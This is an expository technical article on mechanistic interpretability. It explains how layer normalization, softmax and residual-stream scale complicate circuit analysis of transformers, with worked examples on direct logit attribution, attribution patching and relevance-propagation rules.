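# Layer normalization, softmax, attention sinks and residual stream scale as obstacles to circuit analysis in transformers

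## The additive picture of a transformer and the parts it sets aside

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining what a neural network does by splitting its computation into parts and tracing how they affect one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Most current work in that field concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers suit circuit analysis because much of their computation is addition. If a model's output is a sum, an analyst can separate it into the contributions of each part.

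Several standard parts of the transformer do not fit the additive picture. Layer normalization (LN) rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The softmax in attention divides a fixed total weight among tokens, so more weight on one token means less on the others, and much of the weight often goes to a token that carries no useful information. The residual stream also grows in magnitude with depth, so a contribution of a given size has less effect late in the model than early. Analysts handle these problems with approximations, whose accuracy has to be tested empirically.

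### From token to logit

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design roughly as follows.

An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer adds to twice. First, the layer's attention heads work in parallel, each adding a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function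 to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector a final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Normalization also happens inside the layers, and its position matters. Early transformers normalized the output of each block. Modern ones use a pre-norm layout, in which each block receives a normalized copy of the stream:

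$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x^{\text{mid}}))$$

LN touches what a block reads and leaves alone what the block adds. Write $x_0$ for the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The residual stream after the last layer is then

$$r = x_0 + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_l m^l$$

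(a bias vector, if the model has one, is another term). This equation is exact even when the model uses normalization. The difficulty arises when a later component reads $r$.

### Sharing out a logit

Suppose the unembedding were applied directly to $r$. A token's logit would then be the dot product of $r$ with that token's column of $W_U$. Because $r$ is a sum, the logit would be a sum too, with one dot product for each term of $r$. For example, take a made-up model with a four-number residual stream, two heads and one MLP, at the end of the prompt "The capital of France is". Let the column for "Paris" be (1, 1, 0, −1) and the column for "Rome" be (1, 0, 0, 1).

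| Component | Adds to the stream | Share of "Paris" logit | Share of "Rome" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, 1, −1, −2) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| MLP | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Most of the contribution in favor of "Paris" comes from head A, and head B contributes against that token. The embedding raises both tokens' logits by the same amount, so it doesn't change the odds between them. This is one reason analysts often attribute the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

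Real models apply a final LN before the unembedding. To keep the additive decomposition, researchers record the normalization scale, the number by which LN divides the vector, and hold it fixed while they multiply each component's output by the unembedding. This procedure, called direct logit attribution (DLA), estimates a component's direct effect, which is the change in the output when one subtracts the component's contribution from $r$ and recomputes only the final LN. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) writes out both quantities, which differ only because removing a component also changes the LN scale. Expositions often gloss over this difference. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the final LN in its formula for the output, but then introduces DLA by calling the logit a linear function of the summed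 layer outputs, which is true only if the scale is fixed.

### Heads, paths and circuits

An attention head does two jobs that separate cleanly. Writing $x_i$ for the normalized vector that the head reads at position $i$, its attention score for an earlier position $j$ is $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$, divided by a constant. A softmax over all the $j$ turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, the attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is then

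$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, is a matrix that combines an attention head's query and key weights and determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, combines the head's value and output weights and determines what the head copies from those positions.

Most of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that used the split to interpret very small models directly from their weights. In a one-layer model without MLPs, multiplying the embedding, $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding gives a table of how attending to any one token changes every token's logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but parts of it can be interpreted. By the paper's main test, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mostly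 copying tokens. The split also explains some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because its QK part compares "keep" with the current word ("in" or "at"), its OV part links "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), and no part of the head handles all three words together.

With more layers, information can pass through several heads in a row. For two layers of one head each, with the attention patterns fixed and the mixing across positions left out of the notation, the output expands to

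$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_{OV}^{1}W_U + xW_{OV}^{2}W_U + xW_{OV}^{1}W_{OV}^{2}W_U$$

Each term is a path from input to output. The first term is the direct path, which can capture only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The two middle terms pass through one head each. The last passes through both, and Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. In the two-layer model they analyzed, virtual heads made little difference to the loss. The important interaction was one head changing where another attends. A first-layer head copies the identity of each token into the next position. A second-layer head, the induction head, attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at those positions, so after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". The first head affects the second through the second's attention pattern. An expansion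 with fixed patterns misses this effect, so Elhage and colleagues had to expand the attention scores separately.

MLPs do not expand this way at all, because an MLP's output for the sum of two vectors is not the sum of its outputs for each. An analyst can say exactly which components feed an MLP, but needs a further convention to divide its output among them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components (heads, MLP layers, neurons) or features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that stand for something a person can name. Its edges are the flow of information between nodes. Researchers usually want the subgraph to be small and causally responsible for some behaviour. Because every component adds its output to the same residual stream, any component can have an edge to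 any later one, and the full graph is very dense.

The standard causal test is activation patching, which replaces one activation with the value it had on another prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. After a patch, every later softmax and normalization responds as it normally would, whereas DLA computes a component's share of a sum that it assumes to be linear. Patching requires a separate run for each component.

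How much a circuit explains is less settled than the definition suggests. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. At the level of heads and whole MLPs, knocking out another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as knocking out its own. Under one of their two search methods, the difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples.

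### What the 2021 framework left out

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called removing the MLPs a drastic change and a major weakness, and did it partly because they had had little success understanding them. They also left out biases and layer normalization, but considered these omissions superficial. Biases can be simulated with an extra dimension that always equals one, and "up to a variable scaling, layer norm can be merged into adjacent weights".

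An appendix gives the argument. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and the learned weights and biases are also fixed, so an analyst can multiply all of these into the neighbouring matrices. That leaves only the division by the scale, which is multiplication by a single number. It commutes with every matrix along a path, so it reweights all the paths that pass through that LN. In the first layer an analyst can remove even the division, because the layer reads bare embeddings and the embedding matrix can be normalized in advance. The paper also acknowledges that paths through different sets of layers pick up different scales, which makes their importance hard to compare. Its authors expected that batch normalization could replace LN, though with some inconvenience, since it uses fixed statistics after training and can be folded completely into the weights.

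"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" handles attention with a thought experiment. The model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

These were sensible places to start. Fixing the patterns and the scales at their recorded values doesn't change the model's output on the prompt they were recorded from. The scale is also positive and common to all contributions at a position, so it cannot flip a sign or reorder the shares in a table like the one above. Errors arise when the analyst removes or swaps something, or compares one prompt or layer with another. Researchers also learned something about real models from the toy ones, since large models turned out to form many induction heads too. Attention-only models are still used for this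 sort of work. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), for example, starts from the same sum of embeddings and head outputs.

Later papers still use the simplification outside its original setting, though. Barez and colleagues, surveying the whole field five years later, unroll the residual stream into a sum and leave LN out of the notation, citing the 2021 paper. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do the same and note in a footnote that normalization is "often abstracted away". Omitting normalization from a survey's notation does no harm, but ignoring it in a measurement may.

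### Where the nonlinearity sits

Five steps in a transformer are nonlinear. Inside a head, the softmax produces weights that sum to one, so raising one token's score lowers the weight on all the others. The head then multiplies those weights by the values, and because both depend on the residual stream, the product would be nonlinear even without the softmax. In the MLP, the activation function is the nonlinear step; without it, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) points out, the two matrices collapse into a single affine map. Normalization divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. Finally, the softmax at the output makes each probability depend on every logit, which is why the table gives shares of a logit and not of a probability.

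Researchers have focused mostly on MLP activations. MLPs hold roughly two-thirds of a layer's parameters, and their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ladner and Althoff (2026) add in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly, because it computes a visible relation between tokens. This seems right about where a head attends, but less so about the reason it attends there.

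Most work on MLPs uses sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector using a few active units from a very large set. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, also using a few active units. Researchers hope that each unit is a feature whose meaning a person can recognize.

Transcoders let researchers trace features through a whole model if they hold the other nonlinear steps fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), a tracing method for diffusion models, fixes LN's denominator and the attention probabilities at their values for the given input, and replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error. None of these substitutions changes the output on that input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes attention patterns and normalization factors, and Baroni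 and colleagues describe using a constant scale as the most common way to handle LN.

The MLP part of the recipe is itself only a rough approximation. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the outputs of all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoder outputs, without error terms to correct them. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can at least inspect and improve the learned transcoders. For attention patterns and normalization they have only recorded numbers, and the same survey lists extending transcoders to these steps as an open question.

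## What layer normalization does to a sum of contributions

Elhage and colleagues argue that every step of layer normalization can be folded into the neighbouring weights except the division by the normalization scale. This scale depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one component can change what all the others contribute.

### The formulas

LN works on one vector at a time, separately at each token position. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, writes it as

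$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The weights $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is the normalization scale. Implementations usually add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ under the root to avoid dividing by zero. RMSNorm drops the centring and the bias, and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

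$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes layer normalization geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects $x$ onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Dividing by $\sigma$ then rescales the result to length $\sqrt{d}$, which preserves its direction but discards its original length. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, every output therefore lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

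### What folds into the weights

Suppose the next step multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Centring is multiplication by a fixed matrix, $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones. The two steps together are

$$\text{LN}(x)\,W + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,x\,\big[P\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big] + \big[\beta W + b\big]$$

The bracketed terms are fixed, so an analyst can compute them once and use them as the new weights and bias. The analyst must do this for every matrix that takes an LN's output as input: the query, key and value matrices for the LN before attention, the first MLP matrix for the LN before the MLP, and the unembedding for the final LN. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so the analyst needs a separate copy for the unembedding.

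After this step, $\sigma$ is still computed from the centred vector. Applying $P$ to the embeddings and to every weight and bias that writes to the stream removes that dependence too. The stream then has mean zero everywhere, so $\sigma$ equals its root mean square. The model's outputs do not change, because every LN would have removed the mean anyway. Heimersheim therefore treats LN and RMSNorm as equivalent for interpretability.

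The folded terms can be large. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda tested GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The folded bias alone favoured "John" over "Mary" by about 1, compared with a total logit difference of about 3 on the task. The learned weights also affect comparisons between layers. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the weights of the norm before the MLP in LLaMA-2 7B grow almost steadily with depth, so raw MLP matrices from an early and a late layer can't be compared directly until these weights are folded in.

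### Why the division stays

No fixed matrix can replace layer normalization, because a linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, while normalization gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$ (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$).

Elhage and colleagues expected that batch normalization could replace LN. Batch normalization computes a mean and standard deviation for each coordinate across a batch of training examples. At inference it uses stored averages $m$ and $s$, so it is the fixed map $\frac{x-m}{s}\odot\gamma+\beta$, whereas LN computes a new $\sigma$ from each vector. But Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalization performs worse in transformer language models because the distributions in training and at inference differ.

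Dividing by $\sigma$ preserves directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that if a feature lies along a fixed direction in the stream, it also lies along a fixed direction after LN, with its coefficient divided by $\sigma$. The exception is a feature along the all-ones direction, which centring removes. A linear classifier trained to detect the feature can therefore work before or after LN. But the feature's strength after LN depends on the rest of the stream. If the rest of the stream doubles $\sigma$, the same feature is half as strong.

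### An example in two dimensions

For example, if component A writes (3, 0) to a two-coordinate stream and component B writes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4). If we divide by the vector's length, 5, instead of $\sigma$ to keep the numbers simple, the normalized output is (0.6, 0.8).

Without B, the stream is (3, 0) and the output is (1, 0). So B lowered the first coordinate by 0.4, although it wrote nothing there. With the scale frozen at 5, B's share of the first coordinate would be zero.

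| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A's share with the scale frozen at 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B's share with the scale frozen at 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Actual effect of A (output with A minus output without) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Actual effect of B (output with B minus output without) | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The frozen shares add up to the output, but they do not predict the effect of removing a component. The actual removal effects add up to (0.2, 0.6), which is not the output. Because layer normalization is nonlinear, one set of values cannot both add up to the output and give the effect of each removal.

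The discrepancy has a simple general form. Let $r$ be the centred stream, $c$ one component's contribution to it, and $w$ the folded unembedding column for some token. If the scale is $\sigma$ with the component and $\sigma'$ without it, then

$$\text{actual effect} - \text{frozen share} = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)(r-c)\cdot w$$

The last factor is what all the *other* components contribute to the token's logit, before the division. The relative error can therefore be large even for a component that hardly changes the scale. If the others contribute 100 times as much to the logit as it does, a one percent change in scale shifts the logit by as much as the component's own contribution.

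The change in scale depends on the component's size and its alignment with the stream, since $|r-c|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot c + |c|^2$. Removing a component that points along the stream shortens the vector, so normalization scales up the remaining components, while removing one that points against the stream has the reverse effect.

### The Jacobian and its geometry

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives, which gives the effect of a very small change. Let $x$ be a centred column vector, leave out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and write $\sigma = |x|/\sqrt{d}$. A small change $\delta$ in $x$ changes $\sigma$ by $\sigma\,(x^{\top}\delta)/|x|^2$. By the quotient rule, the output $x/\sigma$ then changes by

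$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}-\frac{x\,(x^{\top}\delta)}{\sigma\,|x|^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I-\frac{x\,x^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right)$$

*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives this form for RMSNorm. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the full formula, with centring and $\epsilon$. The $\epsilon$ leaves the cancellation along $x$ very slightly incomplete.

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the change along $x$, because moving along $x$ only changes the vector's length, and the normalization undoes that. A change perpendicular to $x$ leaves the length the same to first order, so the normalization only multiplies it by $1/\sigma$, as a frozen scale would. Freezing the scale is equivalent to deleting the second term in the brackets.

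Neither version is reliable for large changes. In the two-dimensional example, removing B changes the output by (0.4, −0.8). The Jacobian at (3, 4) predicts (0.384, −0.288), which is nearly right for the first coordinate and far off for the second. The frozen scale predicts (0, −0.8), which is correct for the second coordinate but misses the change in the first.

If a contribution is small, its frozen share is a better estimate of its actual effect in high dimensions. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a random contribution has little of its length along $x$. The perpendicular part changes the length of $x$ only to second order. If B had written (0, 0.3) instead of (0, 4), removing it would have moved the first coordinate by only 0.005. Nanda uses the same argument to explain why a gradient estimate should be adequate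 for a small patch, such as one head's output. Trained components don't write random vectors, though, and in GPT-2 Small Baroni and colleagues found that the average gap between frozen shares and actual effects was about half the size of the effects.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured the deleted direction's importance by counting the independent directions that survive in the gradients of untrained residual networks of width 256. The projection accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank, or roughly one direction in 256. This is negligible for training but may matter more for attribution, because the deleted direction is the one along which the stream already lies.

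Attribution patching, the fast method Nanda introduced, works badly when the patch replaces a whole residual stream. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the new activation and the old one. When the activation is the entire stream, part of that difference is minus the old stream, which lies exactly along $x$. The gradient in that direction is zero, so the estimate includes the effect of adding the new vector but misses the effect of removing the old one. Suppose a patch replaces (3, 4) with (−4, 3), a vector of the same length at right angles to it. The true output goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), but the linear estimate is (−0.2, 1.4), the sum of the old and new outputs.

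Nanda expected the approximation to be almost perfect for patches near the last layer, since little besides the unembedding comes after them, but found that LN ruined it. As one remedy, Nanda suggests holding the scale constant while computing the gradient. In this example that gives the exact answer, because the two vectors have the same length. The remedy fails when a patch changes the length. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) does not change the normalized output, but it doubles the output computed with a frozen scale.

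### How the scale connects components

Without normalization, head A has no direct effect on head B if A writes in a direction that B's weights map to zero. With normalization, A still has a direct effect on B, because A's output changes the length of the residual stream vector and so rescales everything B reads.

GPT-2 Small has 25 layer norms, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding. A first-layer attention head writes to the residual stream before 24 of them, so it affects the input to every later MLP and attention layer at its own position. It also affects later positions through keys and values. Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalization makes each component affect almost every later one.

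This complicates drawing a circuit as a sparse graph. Most edges through the scale are probably weak, but few are exactly zero, so the shape of the graph depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff. The edges' strengths also change from prompt to prompt. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this problem in its circuit analysis of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The researchers held the scale constant, a common remedy that deletes every edge through the scale without checking whether it was small. Nanda considers this principled only if the model does not use LN for meaningful computation.

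### Layouts in current models

Everything so far assumes the pre-norm layout. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several others. In the table, $N$ is LN or RMSNorm and $F$ is an attention layer or an MLP.

| Layout | One step | Is the stream a plain sum of the blocks' raw outputs? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x + F(N(x))$ | Yes | GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3, GPT-OSS |
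| Post-norm | $N(x + F(x))$ | No, each step rescales all earlier contributions | The original 2017 transformer |
| Sandwich norm (peri-norm) | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | No, but it is a sum of normalized outputs | Gemma 2, GLM-4, Kolibri-1, Domyn Edge |
| Output norm | $x + N(F(x))$ | No, but it is a sum of normalized outputs | OLMo 2 |

Most of the older classifications come from Srivastava and Kanan, who sorted 16 open models. The two sandwich-norm models from October 2026, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and Domyn Edge, appear in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs.

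Post-norm is the hardest of these to decompose. In a 12-layer post-norm model, the first attention layer's output goes through 24 norms before the unembedding, even along the most direct path, compared with one in a pre-norm model. Everett makes the same point with Jacobians, noting that every gradient path in post-norm runs through the norm's projection, whereas the identity path in pre-norm goes around it. Current large models rarely use post-norm, mainly because deep versions are hard to train.

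Sandwich norm keeps the sum over layers intact but makes it harder to separate contributions within a layer. An attention layer's output is a sum of head outputs, and the extra norm divides this sum by its own scale. Removing one head therefore changes the contributions of all the other heads in that layer, just as removing B changed the first coordinate in the example. The same is true of neurons in an MLP. To measure the contribution of a single head or neuron, an analyst has to freeze this second scale too.

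Output norm has the same problem within a layer, but an advantage between layers. Each block reads the stream directly, so a component that writes in directions the block ignores has no direct effect on it. The names can be confusing. Srivastava and Kanan list OLMo 2 under post-norm and explain the difference in a footnote, and Raschka corrected the placement of the norms in a diagram of OLMo 2 in May 2026, according to the *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*.

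Many models now also normalize queries and keys (QK-Norm). *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as users, and Raschka's gallery lists Kolibri-1 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. An attention score is normally $|q|\,|k|\cos\theta$, where $q$ is the query, $k$ the key and $\theta$ the angle between them. QK-Norm removes the two lengths, leaving the angle and, in most versions, learned weights shared across tokens.

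Key lengths carry information in ordinary models. When Tao and colleagues shuffled them between sequences in 190-million-parameter models, the loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK-Norm.

QK-Norm has mixed effects on circuit analysis. The product $W_{QK}$ no longer determines a head's scores, because the lengths of $q$ and $k$ depend on the query and key matrices separately. But if these matrices have no biases, the scale of the residual stream cancels out of the scores, because dividing $x$ by $\sigma$ also divides $q$ by $\sigma$, and QK-Norm undoes this. QK-Norm doesn't change the OV side of the head, where the values still depend on $\sigma$.

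Diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture over a series of timesteps, often use adaptive LN, in which the model computes the norm's weights and biases from the timestep and the prompt. An analyst can fold these into the model's matrices for one timestep and prompt, but must repeat this for any other combination. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studies FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion model, and warns that this dependence could cause more trouble than ordinary LN, but does not measure how much.

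Much of the evidence on normalization comes from GPT-2, which has the simplest arrangement in the table and no QK-Norm. Some of the newest open models also change the residual stream itself. Raschka's gallery shows Tencent's Hy4, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with four parallel residual streams each. For these models, an analyst has to account for the mixing between streams before analyzing the norms.

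## Treating the normalization scale as a constant

Analysts usually avoid the division by freezing the scale. They run the model on a prompt, record the normalization scale at every LN and token position, and then treat each recorded scale as a constant. This makes LN a linear map plus a constant bias, so they can pass each term of the residual stream through it separately, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes.

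Direct logit attribution freezes only the final LN. Attribution patching can freeze every LN between a component and the output by stopping gradients through each scale, so the forward pass computes the scale as usual and the backward pass treats it as a constant. Relevance propagation, a family of methods for tracing a model's output back to its inputs, also freezes the scale in the backward pass, along with parts of the attention layers and MLPs. Each method mispredicts the effect of an intervention that would change the scale.

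### Direct logit attribution and the direct effect

Let $r$ be the residual stream after the last layer and $c$ one component's output. Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect (DE) and its approximation as

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U, \qquad \text{DLA}(c) = \text{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(c)\,W_U$$

Neither calculation takes much compute. To get the exact direct effect, an analyst subtracts one vector, normalizes the result and multiplies by the unembedding, without rerunning any layer. DLA's main advantage is that its values add up to the logit, which direct effects generally don't.

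Baroni and colleagues computed direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute gap between the two was 49% of the average absolute size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. For a copy of the model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with layer normalization still in place, it was 58% (39% to 75%). The intervals overlap so much that the fine-tuning may not have made any difference.

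An error of 49% does not mean that DLA is wrong by half for a typical head. It is a ratio of two averages, so heads and tokens with large gaps dominate it. It also doesn't reveal whether DLA puts the heads in the right order. Here is a made-up example with three heads:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| DLA, if it inflates every head equally | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
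| DLA, if it underrates head A | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

Both sets of estimates have the same error, but only the first ranks the heads correctly. GPT-2 Small probably doesn't resemble the first set, since Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the sizes of the gap and the effect. That fits the formula for the gap, $(1/\sigma - 1/\sigma')(r-c)\cdot w$, under which a head with a small direct effect can have a large gap. Some rankings are therefore likely to change, but the 49% figure doesn't show how many.

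The gap should be smaller for logit differences. There, $w$ in the formula becomes the difference between the two tokens' unembedding columns, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels. Suppose the other components contribute 30 to the logit for "Mary" and 27 to the logit for "John", and removing a head changes the scale by 1%. The gap is then about 0.3 for the "Mary" logit but only about 0.03 for the difference. This prediction rests on the formula alone, because the test on GPT-2 Small covered only single logits.

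*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how GPT-2 Small compares numbers, provides some direct evidence on this. Its main analysis multiplied component outputs by the unembedding and ignored the final LN. The paper then checked the results by patching, which meant replacing a component's contribution on its direct path, recomputing the normalization, and comparing the logits before and after. For the three most important neurons of one MLP layer, and for their sum, the results of the two methods differed only in magnitude. The paper concluded that worries about the simpler method were "not dire". That is reassuring for this task, although single neurons are the easiest case because each one changes the scale very little.

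*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damaged layers, also holds the scale of the final RMSNorm constant. It subtracts the mean logit over the vocabulary from every logit before measuring a layer's impact. This removes the part shared by all tokens, much as a logit difference does.

*The Hydra Effect* treats the frozen calculation as corresponding to the direct effect in causal inference, whereas Baroni and colleagues treat it as an approximation with a large error. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If the final scale counts as a separate variable between the component and the logits, a direct effect should hold it fixed, and DLA is exact. If the final LN is part of the output step, the scale should be allowed to change. Either convention is defensible, but a researcher who wants to know what happens when a head is removed needs the second one.

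### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs of activation patching with a first-order Taylor estimate. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, usually a logit difference, and let $a$ be some activation with the value $a_{\text{clean}}$ on one prompt and $a_{\text{corr}}$ on the other. Then

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx \nabla_a f(a_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})$$

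where everything else about the run on the corrupted prompt stays the same. The estimate extends the tangent of $f$ from the corrupted value to the clean one. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model at once, so the full set of estimates costs two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda worked out the saving for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, and attribution patching costs about as much as four.

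In 2023, Nanda published a test of the method on GPT-2 Small. It gave decent estimates for the outputs of single heads but bad ones for whole residual streams, which Nanda attributed to LN having zero gradient in the direction of the residual stream vector. Nanda recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and checking them with actual patching. False negatives are the main danger in that setting, because researchers don't check components the method scores near zero.

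Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ran the first systematic comparison of fast substitutes for activation patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the other existing methods they tried, but it had two failure modes that produced significant false negatives. In the first, attention is so concentrated that the softmax has almost no gradient, so they recompute the softmax instead of relying on the gradient. In the second, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so they block the gradient through some layers in turn so that the component isn't missed. They also give a way to bound the probability that false negatives remain. Neither fix changes how attribution patching treats LN.

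Nanda's own remedy was to hold the scale constant in the backward pass. But LN may not be the main problem. When Baroni and colleagues removed LN from GPT-2 Small and repeated the residual-stream test, attribution patching was no more accurate.

### RelP's rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient. They still take the difference between the two activations. They multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output backward through a network and divides it among the inputs of each layer so that the total is conserved. In practice this means running an ordinary backward pass with some quantities held constant:

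| Step | Forward computation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| LN or RMSNorm | $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ | The scale $\sigma$ |
| Activation function | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | The factor $\Phi(x)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$ | The weights $A_{ij}$ |
| Gate in an MLP | $u(x)\,g(x)$ | Half of the product |

The normalization rule treats the scale as a constant. Without it, relevance "collapses" at each layer normalization because the derivative in the direction of the input is almost zero. Multiplying the gradient by the whole input therefore gives almost zero, however large the output is. With the scale fixed, the same multiplication gives the centred input divided by the scale.

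The activation rule does something similar for the curved functions inside MLPs. The usual choices, GELU and SiLU, both multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. An ordinary gradient uses the slope of the curve at the current point, whereas RelP uses the factor, which is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. The two slopes can differ a lot. For SiLU at an input of −1.28, the gradient is close to zero, while the factor is about 0.22.

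RelP keeps the recorded attention weights fixed and passes relevance back only through the values. Like any method that fixes attention patterns, it gives no credit to a component that only changes where a later head attends, such as the first head in an induction circuit.

The gate rule applies to MLPs that multiply two branches, such as those in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. If both branches depend on the same input, the product rule counts that input twice. Suppose the branches are $2x$ and $3x$, with $x = 1$. The output is 6, but the gradient is 12, so input times gradient gives 12. Halving the gradient at the product gives the correct total of 6.

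Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that with these four rules the contributions add up exactly to the output, at least for architectures like Llama's. Once the scale, the attention weights and the activation factors are treated as constants, every step except the gated product is linear, and input times gradient recovers a linear function's output. The gated product is quadratic, so input times gradient gives twice its output, and the half rule corrects for this.

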